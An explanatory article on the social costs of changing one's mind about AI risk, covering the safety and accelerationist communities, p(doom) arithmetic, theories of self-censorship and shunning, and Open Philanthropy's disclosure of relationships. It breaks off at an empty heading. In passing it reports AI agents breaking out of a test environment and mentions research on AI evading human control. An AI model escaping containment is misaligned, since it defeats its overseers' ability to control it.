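# The social costs of changing one's mind about AI risk

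## Which communities are these, and what counts as moving toward the other side?

The social costs of changing one's mind about AI risk are the losses that other people impose on someone who publicly moves toward a view their own circle opposes. That person may lose a friendship, a room in a shared house, a grant, or a job, or may only feel that colleagues have stopped listening. The disputed risk is that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and then die out or permanently lose any say over their future. Some people in this debate think this is likely enough that the world should slow the technology down. Others think the danger is tiny or invented and that delay would do the real harm.

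Most people who work on AI belong to neither group. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. The two groups are small but matter because, according to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, a Spanish guide to them from September 2026, their members work where the decisions are made.

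### The safety community

The safety community is a set of overlapping networks whose members treat advanced AI as a possible catastrophe and work to prevent it. One of its roots is the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, a forum on bias and probability that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded in 2009. Yudkowsky had co-founded a research institute in 2000 to hasten advanced AI. He then examined whether such AI might be dangerous and decided that he had been wrong. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, became closely associated with the argument that a superhuman AI could destroy people without hating them, simply because they are in its way. Yudkowsky's public change of mind is therefore part of the community's early history.

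The other root is effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. It began in Oxford around 2009 with the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and its early causes included malaria nets. Many members later reasoned that if future generations count as much as the present one, preventing extinction saves more lives than anything else, and they ranked AI as the top threat. In Xataka's summary, the rationalists diagnose the problem while the effective altruists fund and staff the response. AI safety and EA are distinct, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) points out, but they share so many donors and conferences that the public can hardly tell them apart.

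Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and global health has so far taken the largest share of the couple's giving. A member of its staff wrote in May 2026, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that the organisation expected to move about $1 billion of the couple's money that year for AI alone. The same writer remarked in the comments that money from other funders is scarcer.

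A cluster of organisations in and near Berkeley surrounds the funder and the forum. It includes MIRI; METR, which measures what AI systems can do; and Palisade Research, where a former Anthropic security engineer and his colleagues study how AI might evade human control. Members often live and socialise together as well as work together.

The line between the community and the AI companies is harder to draw. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Tuna told the magazine that they had since moved the Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher quoted in Transformer, made a comparison with the oil industry. If people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil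 companies, he said, an observer might suspect that something was going wrong. Members of the community can therefore disagree about whether taking a job at an AI company is loyal service or desertion.

For years the community worked quietly through researchers, executives and the policymakers it could reach. In 2026 it turned to the public, at first with modest results. Transformer estimated that a March protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The community's standing changed that summer and autumn. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents broke out of a test environment, and in September an unknown Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Within days the heads of rival laboratories agreed that development should slow, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous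 Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The blogger thezvi, who is on the worried side, reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that large majorities in polls favored slowing AI, though voters in one poll ranked AI only 22nd among 39 issues.

### Accelerationists and techno-optimists

Accelerationists want AI developed faster. The online movement called effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began in 2022 among anonymous accounts on X, and its founders named it as a parody of effective altruism. Its best-known advocate posts as Based Beff Jezos. In 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Techno-optimists are a wider group who believe technology does far more good than harm when left largely unrestricted. Many are investors and founders who would not use the e/acc label.

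Their common text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good comes from growth, which has three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth for ever. He claims that markets and technology together form an upward spiral, and he describes accelerationism as the deliberate effort to keep that spiral going. Because AI could cure diseases and prevent accidents, he argues that any slowdown in its development costs lives, and he calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder".

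In the next section, "The Enemy", Andreessen lists "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he describes as a six-decade campaign of demoralisation. He says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. In his view, people captured by these ideas suffer from a bitter resentment that gives them mistaken values, and techno-optimists should help them find their way out. He ends with an invitation to join and a list of "patron saints" that puts Based Beff Jezos first, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith.

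Anyone in these circles who grows worried would find mixed signals here. Andreessen praises free inquiry and quotes Richard Feynman's preference for questions without answers over answers that nobody may question. But on Andreessen's terms, a member who came to favour a slower pace would be supporting something close to killing, and it is hard to see how friends at dinner would keep separating the person from the idea. His argument about lives lost also assumes, without much defence, that the danger is negligible. If the danger has even a modest probability, moving quickly would put lives at risk too.

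Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a 2023 conversation on the subject, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026). By then the camp also had political money through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend without limit on American elections). The network has reported raising more than $75 million from venture capitalists and AI executives, and Transformer notes that it claims $140 million.

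This camp's usual insult for people who fear an AI catastrophe is "doomer". David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Some people who fear a catastrophe use the word for themselves; Coxon told an interviewer that he was "definitely a doomer". Officials have joined the dispute too. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an opinion piece in a London student newspaper, describes a September post by an X account linked to the Department of War that said the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

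Each camp now explains the other by its funding. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying attacks on people who warn about AI, though he concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a premeditated campaign. Its evidence includes shared donors, past employers and the fact that one person has had an EA Forum account since 2015. These links show that people know each other, but are far from showing that they coordinated. They also show how easily outsiders count people as members who might not consider themselves members. Tuna, who co-funds much of this work, prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label".

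### One number, several disagreements

Members of both camps often sum up their position as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term comes from LessWrong, and people in the Bay Area open conversations by asking for one another's p(doom). Yudkowsky's is above 95%, and Andreessen's is zero. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within a century. The mean was 14.4% because a minority gave high estimates.

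A single figure compresses at least two estimates: whether very powerful AI arrives by some date, and how likely catastrophe is if it does. To a rough approximation,

p(doom by 2040) = P(powerful AI by 2040) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI).

Three invented forecasters can reach the same result and agree on almost nothing:

| Forecaster | Powerful AI by 2040 | Catastrophe if it arrives | p(doom) by 2040 | Policy |
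|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% | Slow down, because researchers need the time |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% | Do not slow down, because a less careful rival would take the lead |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% | Ban the research now, while nobody is close |

In the table, A and B disagree only about what a slowdown would do. Suppose A decides powerful AI is further off and lowers her probability that it arrives by 2040 from 90% to 20%. Her p(doom) by 2040 drops from 9% to 2%. Friends may think she has stopped believing in the danger, even though she thinks AI is as dangerous as before.

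People's actual estimates are just as sensitive to the wording of the question. In 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of extinction at about 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10 to 20% after taking others' opinions into account. A change in someone's estimate is therefore weak evidence that they have changed sides, and people can completely reverse their views on policy while keeping the same estimate.

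### Belief, speech and action

A person who changes their mind may first hold the new belief privately, then state it, and then act on it. From here on, "dissent" means public disagreement, so it begins when the person states the belief, but holding the belief privately is already a burden.

Ines is an invented researcher who works at a Berkeley non-profit on ways to detect deception in AI systems. A grant pays her salary, and she lives with three people in the same field. Her p(doom) is 40% and she wants a pause. After a year of experiments that go better than she expected, she privately puts it at 5% and thinks a pause would do more harm than good.

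As long as she keeps her new view to herself, nobody notices the change. When a housemate asks for her number, she may change the subject, which is self-censorship. She may also repeat the old 40%, which is preference falsification, or stating in public a view she does not hold in private. Either way, her housemates still think she agrees with them.

Ines moves to speech when she publishes her reasons on LessWrong. Some readers dispute her experiments, in keeping with the forum's ideals. Others ask who has been talking to her, and her director wonders whether she still wants to do the job.

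Action would mean taking a job that involves capabilities work (making AI systems more capable rather than safer), campaigning against a bill to slow AI, or founding a company, as former researchers from the forecasting group Epoch AI did with Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. The objection to action is different in kind, because people who still hold the 40% estimate think Ines is now adding to their own chance of dying, and her sincerity doesn't address that. A friend could consistently defend her essay and still not forgive her for taking the job.

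People can also take one of these steps without the others. Another researcher might take the same job with her p(doom) still at 40%, for the pay or in the hope of making the company more careful, and an onlooker who sees only the job cannot tell her from Ines. Coxon took a long time to act on his beliefs. He worried about superintelligence while he worked at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which engineers train a model on vast amounts of data, and a friend's argument that this work endangered the world did not persuade him. Hindustan Times reports that he assumed governments would step in if a slowdown became necessary. When he resigned from Anthropic, he spoke out at the same time. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he had been there four months, two short of when his shares would have vested. He kept his OpenAI shares, whose value he has not disclosed, and later said he was not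 sure that leaving had been the right decision.

### What a dissenter can lose

Standing is usually lost first, because no one has to decide to take it away. People cite Ines less, or read her next paper looking for a motive. Friendships may end in an open quarrel, but a gradual drop in invitations is harder to prove or respond to. People who live with others in the same cause may also lose their housing. Losses of funding and employment are the easiest to document, because formal gatekeepers make those decisions. They are also the easiest to defend, since a non-profit that exists to prevent a catastrophe has some reason to hire people who expect one. Damage to self-image is the only one of these losses that other people don't impose. Someone who has spent ten years thinking of herself as helping to save the world has to decide what those years were for, and that can keep her from changing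 her mind at all, before any friend objects.

Not every loss that follows a change of mind is a punishment. Ines may see less of her old friends because they bore her now, and a grant may end because the project was weak. Outsiders rarely have enough information to tell whether a loss is a punishment, and the dissenter may not either.

People cross in both directions. An engineer at a start-up whose investors admire Andreessen can come to think AI is dangerous. She faces the same three steps but risks different losses. The people around her are less likely to share a house or a grant-maker with her, and more likely to control her shares and her next round of investment.

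Some dissenters want their own community to go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the safety movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Others want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, which many of their colleagues will not ask for. Members can criticise the field without becoming dissenters or losing their good standing. When a 2024 survey asked 17 prominent safety experts about the field's mistakes, the main answers were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular, Transformer reports. Members get into trouble when they criticise colleagues by name or protest outside their offices.

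## Why would people who praise changing one's mind punish it?

The rationalist community teaches its members to welcome evidence that they are wrong, and Andreessen's manifesto praises free inquiry. People in both camps can hold these ideals sincerely and still make life hard for someone who switches sides. Economists and psychologists have described several ways this happens, mostly by studying churches, campuses and football crowds. They did not study rationalists or accelerationists, so applying their results to the AI debate is an inference, and in places a weak one.

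### What listeners infer from a doubt

An audience cannot see a speaker's values. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), the economist Glenn Loury explains how this affects a group that cares deeply about a cause. Listeners who know that a speaker shares their aims can accept unwelcome facts from him, because any attempt he makes to influence them will serve those aims. Someone with different aims might use the same facts to mislead them. Listeners therefore ask what type of person would say such a thing, and may never ask whether it is true. Loury regards this ad hominem reasoning, which textbooks list as a fallacy, as a vital defence against manipulation.

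His argument rests on only two assumptions. The members most faithful to the group's values are generally the ones who most want to stay in good standing, and the group has a practice of shutting out people who speak against those values. If both hold, a listener who hears a stranger speak against the values should think it more likely that he is unfaithful, since a faithful member would have had more to lose by speaking. Her inference is statistically sound, but only because of the punishment. If the group stopped shutting people out, loyal members would speak as freely as disloyal ones, and speaking against the group's values would no longer be evidence of disloyalty.

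Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose a community has 100 members who joined because they think AI may kill everyone. Seventy have no doubts. Twenty are loyal but doubtful, like Ines, the researcher who privately lowered her estimate: they still care about preventing a catastrophe but now think it unlikely, or think a pause would backfire. The other ten are opportunists, who want a well-paid job at an AI company and always voice doubt because it excuses the move. If *s* is the number of loyal doubters who speak, then

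P(opportunist, given that the person voices doubt) = 10 / (10 + *s*).

| Loyal doubters who speak | Loyal doubters who stay silent | Doubters the listener hears | Chance that a given speaker is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 67% |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 100% |

Nobody in the table changes their beliefs from one row to the next. When 15 loyal doubters go quiet, the remaining five look twice as suspect, and the listener counts only 15 of the 30 doubters. Later withdrawals also do more damage than early ones. When the first of the 20 loyal doubters goes quiet, suspicion of the others rises by about one percentage point, compared with about eight when only two are left and one goes quiet.

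The table leaves open why anyone would fall silent to begin with. Loury (2026), in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, a lecture he gave at Stanford, described the choice from the speaker's side. She has information her audience would not like. She weighs her chance of persuading them against the risk that they will file her under the wrong kind of person, a label he thinks is hard to shake off later. Loury gave the model in words, but it goes easily into symbols. Let *q* be her chance of persuading the audience, *B* the value she puts on doing so, *m* the chance that they take her for an opportunist, and *C* the harm to her if they do. She speaks if

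*q* × *B* > *m* × *C*.

Suppose *q* is 30%, *B* is 50 and *C* is 30, so that speaking is worth 15 to her. If all 20 loyal doubters speak, *m* is 33% and the expected cost is 10, so she speaks, and so do the other 19, who face the same calculation. If only five speak, *m* is 67% and the expected cost is 20, so she keeps quiet, and the five soon stop for the same reason. Speaking is worthwhile only if more than about ten loyal doubters do it. The same hundred people, with the same beliefs and fears, can therefore end up speaking openly or staying silent, depending on how many spoke at the start. This is why Loury calls self-censorship an equilibrium. It can persist without anyone organising it, and one person speaking out cannot end it.

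Declaring one's good faith does not help much. Loury's example is the phrase "Some of my best friends are...", which speakers once meant literally but listeners now take as a warning that something bigoted is coming. By asking not to be judged a bigot, the speaker shows that he knows how his words will sound. By the same logic, a safety researcher who opens an essay with three paragraphs on how seriously she takes extinction may only be warning readers that she is about to say something that sounds dismissive of it.

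Loury's best real example is the 1980s campaign to make American universities sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. He argues that the university presidents who cared most about fighting racism also worried most about what student activists thought of them, so they gave in early even if they considered the policy unwise. In his account, open resistance then increasingly came from presidents with a record of indifference, and so became an accurate sign of indifference. He names liberals who did object in public, and he does not argue that selling was wrong. He complains that campuses never debated the question. This is his own reading of events, and he gives no counts of who resisted.

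### Where Loury's account strains

The inference works on strangers, but Ines's housemates have eaten breakfast with her for years and don't need statistics to decide whether she is sincere. On Loury's theory, they should be the last people to turn on her. Loury also discusses a case that fits the theory just as badly. Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, had to resign in 1988 after a speech that described too vividly how ordinary Germans had admired Hitler. His critics agreed that he was a lifelong opponent of Nazism. Loury suggests that some of them thought they had to punish him anyway, because real neo-Nazis would otherwise feel freer to talk that way.

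One motive is deterrence, which can operate even between close friends. A housemate might tell Ines that her essay is honest but that a lobbyist for an AI company will be quoting it within the week. Loury made a related point in his Stanford lecture, that when colleagues, donors, journalists and future employers all read the same words, the harshest reader determines the consequences for the writer. An essay on LessWrong has roughly that readership.

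Opportunists also probably don't always speak publicly, since someone who only wants the salary can take the job and say nothing. If two of the ten opportunists argue in public, and all 20 loyal doubters do, the chance that a given speaker is an opportunist falls to 2 in 22, or 9%.

Research on dissent inside groups gives some support to that more generous reading. In four studies by Packer and colleagues, strongly committed members reported that they had spoken up for the group's sake. In two experiments, such members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm might harm the group, but not after thinking about how it might harm them personally. The same pattern appeared in what people wrote in a simulated online chat room. If that is generally true, loyalty leads some people to speak, and Loury's first assumption does not settle what listeners should infer from dissent.

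*Redefining Loyalty* (2026) offers a comparison from politics. It examines whether Republicans who backed Kamala Harris, and others, saw that choice as putting country above party. It notes earlier findings that people who identify strongly with a group judge deviants more severely, but are also more likely to dissent when they think the group has betrayed its own values. Ines would describe herself as that kind of dissenter, but her readers have to guess whether she is, and what happens to her depends on their guess.

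### Thresholds

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran offers another explanation for the same silence. He argues that a person deciding what to say in public weighs the outcome she wants, how others will treat her, and the discomfort of hiding what she thinks. One voice in a large group hardly affects the outcome, so her decision depends mostly on the other two. How others treat her depends on how many people have already taken her side, so each person has a threshold, the number of people who must speak before she will.

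Suppose that in the community of 100, the ten opportunists speak regardless, but each of the 20 loyal doubters waits until a certain number of others have spoken. The most willing needs ten others, the next needs 11, and so on up to 29. The ten opportunists are enough for the first loyal doubter to speak, which makes 11, enough for the second, and the chain continues until all 30 doubters have spoken. If the most willing loyal doubter needs 11 others instead of ten, she stays silent, and so does everyone behind her. The community then hears only the ten opportunists. An outsider would conclude that the first community was in turmoil and the second nearly unanimous, although they differ only in one person's threshold.

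Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including leading dissidents. He also thought that long silence eventually changes private opinion, because people learn which views are possible partly from what others say. A newcomer to a Berkeley research office who hears no objections to a pause may reasonably conclude that there are no good ones.

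The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so almost any sudden shift will fit it afterwards. The laboratory heads' sudden agreement in September 2026 that development should slow looked like a Kuran cascade, but they had also all seen July's break-out at OpenAI. People who get the same news at the same time will change their positions together even if none of them had been hiding their views.

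### Costly membership

Loury and Kuran treat the punishment of dissent as a sad by-product, but the economist Laurence Iannaccone gives a reason why a group might benefit from being demanding. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) and *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), he asked why churches that require odd clothes, special diets or abstinence from ordinary pleasures often outlast churches that require little. Members of a congregation create its benefits for one another, such as singing, company and help when someone is ill. A person who enjoys these and gives nothing back makes them worse for everyone, and no pastor can measure how much warmth each member contributes.

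A strange and demanding rule helps with the problem by putting off people who want the benefits without contributing much. It also raises the contributions of those who stay, because a person who can't drink or dance with the neighbours has more time for church. Iannaccone thought a church could be too strict, and so lose people it would have liked to keep.

The safety community makes some demands of this sort. Members may move to an expensive city, give up better-paid work, and work on a subject their relatives find strange. Believing in an AI catastrophe long set people apart, much as odd clothes would, and keeping the belief despite mockery assured other believers that it was sincere. If Ines drops the belief and keeps her room, her grant and her invitations, she shows the other members that they could have had all this without believing. They can resent that without suspecting her of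 anything. The demands also make it harder for her to leave, because after years of meeting them she will have fewer friends elsewhere.

The comparison with sects is flawed because sects are seldom rich. The amount of money Coefficient Giving now spends probably attracts half-committed people faster than peculiar beliefs repel them. The community might then need to watch members' opinions more closely, since low pay no longer screens out the half-committed. Or, with so many professional jobs, the field might behave like an ordinary profession and have little use for tests of faith. Iannaccone's theory is consistent with both possibilities, so it explains why shunning might be useful to a community but does not show that any particular community does it.

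Accelerationists ask less of their members. Anyone can add "e/acc" to an X profile and later remove it, and by Iannaccone's logic, leaving such a loose group would provoke little anger. A founder who shares investors and board seats with other techno-optimists has closer ties to the group and more to lose by leaving.

### The black sheep experiments

The Portuguese psychologist José Marques, working in Belgium with Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens, found that people judge deviants in their own group more harshly than they judge outsiders. He called this the "black sheep effect". The experiments started from social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups and so tend to favour them. A simple reading of the theory would predict that groups go easy on their own bad members.

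In the first experiment, Belgian students rated either a Belgian or a North African whom the researchers presented as likeable or unlikeable. The traits were equally typical of both groups. The students rated the likeable Belgian above the likeable North African, but the unlikeable Belgian below the unlikeable North African.

The second experiment was based on the riot at the Heysel stadium in Brussels in May 1985, which supporters of an English football club started and in which about 40 people died. The researchers asked Belgian students to imagine that the rioters had been Belgian, or German, and to rate them on traits taken from the next day's newspapers. The students also reported how well they knew football. Marques (1988) explains in *Categorização social, identidade social e homogeneidade de outgroup* that this let him test three competing predictions. Social identity theory in its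 simple form predicted milder ratings for Belgian hooligans. A rival theory, that people judge familiar things more extremely, predicted harsher ratings for Belgians, especially from students who knew football well. Marques and his colleagues predicted harsher ratings for Belgians regardless of how well the students knew football, and the results matched their prediction.

In a further experiment, students judged an insider or an outsider who had either kept or broken a norm. The norm either mattered to both groups or belonged to the students' own group alone. Students judged insiders and outsiders alike when the norm mattered to both groups, and the black sheep effect appeared only when the norm was their own. Marques concluded that disparaging a bad member indirectly favours the group, because it protects the other members' reputation.

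How strongly people identify with a group also affects how they judge its members. In *Protecting the Ingroup* (2001), Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues gave 63 psychology students in Belgium descriptions of four psychologists. Three were admirable, and the fourth interrupted his patients and mixed up their records. While the students read, a tape played facts about Andorra, and afterwards they answered 32 multiple-choice questions on it. Students who identified strongly with psychologists judged the bad one more harshly than the others did, and their performance on the Andorra questions indicated that he had taken up more of their attention. The researchers suggest that committed members work to find grounds for deciding that such a person does not really belong, much as a group might say that a departed member was never truly one of them.

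Coull and colleagues also describe a 1998 experiment by Marques and others in which people disparaged a deviant much more when they had to answer for their judgments to their own group than to outsiders. People who comment under their own names on the community's main forum also have to answer to their own group.

These findings are weaker evidence that AI dissenters are shunned than they first appear. The students only filled in rating scales and did not exclude anyone. The people they rated were invented hooligans and an incompetent therapist, none of whom had reached an honest conclusion after careful thought. Lewis and Sherman found the harsher treatment only in groups that people saw as tightly unified, which might describe a shared house in Berkeley but hardly everyone who worries about AI. Researchers who thought the published studies had too few participants ran six new experiments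 in France and the United States and found no substantial difference between judgments of deviant insiders and deviant outsiders.

Other research points the other way. Ireland (2024) describes the intergroup sensitivity effect, in which people resist criticism of their group less when it comes from a member, because they find it more constructive and legitimate. *When group members dissent* (Reiman and Killoran, 2022) directly tested this effect against the opposing one. *Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members* (Bettencourt, Manning and colleagues, 2015) used more than 1,100 effect sizes to compare three theories of why people judge some group members so extremely. Researchers have plenty of data but disagree about what produces the effect and when.

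The two effects may be compatible if the group's reaction depends on what the insider is doing. A member who tells the group that it argues badly is trying to improve it, and may get a better hearing than a stranger would. A member who says the group's central belief is false has, in her listeners' eyes, partly stopped being a member, so it's unclear whether she would still get that better hearing.

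### How people judge those who change their minds

Some experiments on changing one's mind are more encouraging. Leslie John, Martha Jeong, Francesca Gino and Laura Huang (2019) studied people who stick to a position after the evidence turns against it. At a start-up pitch competition, most entrepreneurs refused to back down when challenged, although the judges were more impressed by those who backed down. In follow-up experiments, observers saw such people as less confident but more intelligent. Harvard has since revoked Gino's tenure over data in other papers. She denies falsifying it, but independent replications would be useful. Taken at face value, the results suggest that people overestimate what they will lose by admitting a mistake.

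In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (2017), which combined 15 studies with about 5,500 participants, Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt compared leaders who had first defended a position on moral grounds with leaders who had defended it on practical grounds. When both kinds changed their minds, audiences judged those who had made a moral case more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support. The penalty was largest among people who disliked the new position, but people who fully agreed with it imposed one too.

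The two results probably differ because they involve different kinds of position. An entrepreneur who revises a sales forecast has learned something, while a politician who defends a policy she once called wrong seems to have broken a promise. Opinions on AI risk can be forecasts or moral commitments. "I put the chance of catastrophe at 40%" is a forecast, and a good forecaster should change it when evidence arrives. "Building this is gambling with every child alive" is a moral commitment, as is Andreessen's opposing claim that preventable deaths from slowing AI amount to murder. The more a person has relied on moral claims to win people over, the more harshly she will be judged for retracting them, even by those she now agrees with.

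Both studies asked people to judge strangers. A friend has more evidence of Ines's honesty than any participant had of an invented senator's, and may also feel more let down.

### Which changes do rationalist norms protect?

The rationalist community has tried harder than most to make changing one's mind respectable. Members state their beliefs as probabilities, so they can move from 40% to 30% without implying that their earlier view was foolish. They call this an "update" and mean it as praise. In his 2008 essay *Leave a Line of Retreat*, Yudkowsky advised readers to imagine how they would live if a cherished belief turned out to be false, so that fear of the answer would not bias their judgment.

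Norms like these could make speaking more worthwhile even for people who still fear punishment. In the earlier example, a speaker weighed a benefit of 15 against a penalty that rose with the suspicion around her. If her readers judge arguments on their merits, her chance of persuading them might rise from 30% to 45%, which would raise the benefit to 22.5. The tipping point would then fall from about ten loyal speakers to about four, even if the community were no kinder.

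It is less clear whether the norms apply to large changes. Someone who lowers her estimate of the risk from 40% to 30% keeps the same job and supports the same policies, and her friends can congratulate her without losing anything. At 5%, she may conclude that her employer should not exist. The rule about following evidence is the same in both cases, but in the second it conflicts with the belief that brought the group together. The black sheep experiments suggest that people react most strongly to breaches of norms specific to their group. A safety researcher who lowers her estimate that far follows one such norm by updating on evidence, but breaks another by no longer believing that the risk is high.

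Yudkowsky's reversal doesn't settle whether the community punishes people for changing their minds, because the community formed around the view he moved to. The people who might have felt abandoned were the AI enthusiasts of around 2000.

Severe criticism of the rationalist community does appear on LessWrong. *Book Review*, an essay there about the journalist David McRaney's *How Minds Change*, tells readers that the community "has been a failure" and has become insular, then jokes that they should put down their pitchforks. But the failure it describes is that too few outsiders have taken up the case for AI safety, which is the community's own goal. Its author shares that goal and criticises how the community has pursued it. A single essay proves little, but this is what one would expect to find if people were free to criticise the community's methods but not its aim.

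Researchers could run a better test without much difficulty. They could show forum readers two equally well-argued versions of the same essay, one in which the writer's risk estimate falls from 40% to 5% and one in which it rises from 5% to 40%, and ask them to rate the reasoning and the writer's motives. If readers were harder on the writer who became less worried, that would suggest a double standard but not prove one. People who fear extinction have a reason to check reassuring news more carefully than alarming news, because wrongly relaxing would do them far more harm than wrongly worrying. But a group that judges reassuring arguments more harshly for years will hear alarming arguments often and reassuring ones rarely, and will find it hard to tell whether the reassuring ones were bad.

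The same essay retells McRaney's story of Charlie Veitch, a professional conspiracy theorist who believed that the American government had staged the attacks of 11 September 2001. The BBC took him and several others to meet demolition experts and Pentagon officials and to sit in a flight simulator. The others dismissed the evidence, but Veitch admitted that he had been wrong. His former allies accused him of taking money from the BBC and the FBI, and the broadcaster Alex Jones called him a double agent. McRaney thinks only Veitch changed his mind because he had already started to make friends in an unrelated spiritual scene and so had somewhere else to go. Former members of the Westboro Baptist Church told McRaney that they too had made connections outside the church before giving up its doctrines. A researcher whose friends, rent and salary all come from the safety community has no such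 friends to turn to outside it, though how many researchers are in that position is an empirical question.

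## How closely do home, work, love and friendship overlap in the Bay Area safety community?

For some members the overlap is nearly complete. They live with colleagues, find partners inside the community and depend on funders whom they also meet at parties. The evidence comes from a few official disclosures, press reports and members' own accounts, and none of it shows how many people live this way. It probably describes a core group in and around Berkeley much better than a policy researcher in Washington or a LessWrong reader in Leeds.

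### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-documented case involves the community's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. In March 2017 it published its reasons for recommending a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy wanted a say inside one of the few organisations it thought might build transformative AI, so it expected the partnership to do more good than the money.

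Open Philanthropy's page on its grant to OpenAI ended by disclosing that Karnofsky, who headed Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Both researchers were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy presented such ties as an advantage, expecting "informal relationships" between its staff and OpenAI's to help them communicate productively. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. It then consulted OpenAI's leaders, other AI laboratories, safety organisations and its own technical advisers. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among the advisers it consulted on this grant, or whether anyone recused themselves. Critics within effective altruism, who knew about the ties only because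 Open Philanthropy had voluntarily disclosed them, later complained about this omission.

There is no public evidence that anyone in that house held back an opinion. But a resident who decided the grant was a mistake and said so would have been criticising one housemate's employer and another's judgment while living with both of them.

### What the funder stopped publishing

Five months later, in August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped including relationships in its public accounts of grants, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. It explained that its thinking about which information was important to share had evolved, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy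 of staff and grantees.

Open Philanthropy would not rule out grants to people its staff knew, because it thought doing so would mean missing some of its best opportunities. Staff still had to report relevant relationships internally, and the people who approved grants considered those relationships before deciding.

The privacy argument has force, since a junior employee's love life does not become public business because her employer makes grants. Internal reporting also meets the funder's main need by warning decision-makers about bias. It helps applicants less. An applicant who has criticised a well-known researcher has no way to check whether the person reading her proposal lives with him, so she may become more careful about whom she criticises.

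*Among the AI Doomsayers*, a *New Yorker* report (Marantz, 2024), quotes an anonymous employee of an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy as saying that people "just laughed" at a question about the conflict-of-interest policy. Open Philanthropy did have written rules, and by 2025 it was publishing a summary of them, *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, with sections on grant investigations, gifts and personal investments.

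Coefficient Giving's current *Conflict of Interest Policy* says that many team members are active in, or have close personal ties to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. It adds that these connections give staff useful context and also create actual, potential or perceived conflicts. By default, the public cannot learn which team members have such ties.

GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, still names people when it discloses relationships. Its *Relationship Disclosures* page reports that Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, recuses herself from GiveWell's board decisions about two people who help select some of Anthropic's directors, and about the organisations they lead. GiveWell also disclosed that its chief executive sat on Open Philanthropy's board of managers, while an Open Philanthropy officer sat on GiveWell's board. GiveWell's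 example shows that a funder can disclose some of its relationships. But board seats and past jobs are less sensitive than living arrangements, so it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy could have kept its old practice without hurting anyone.

### Houses

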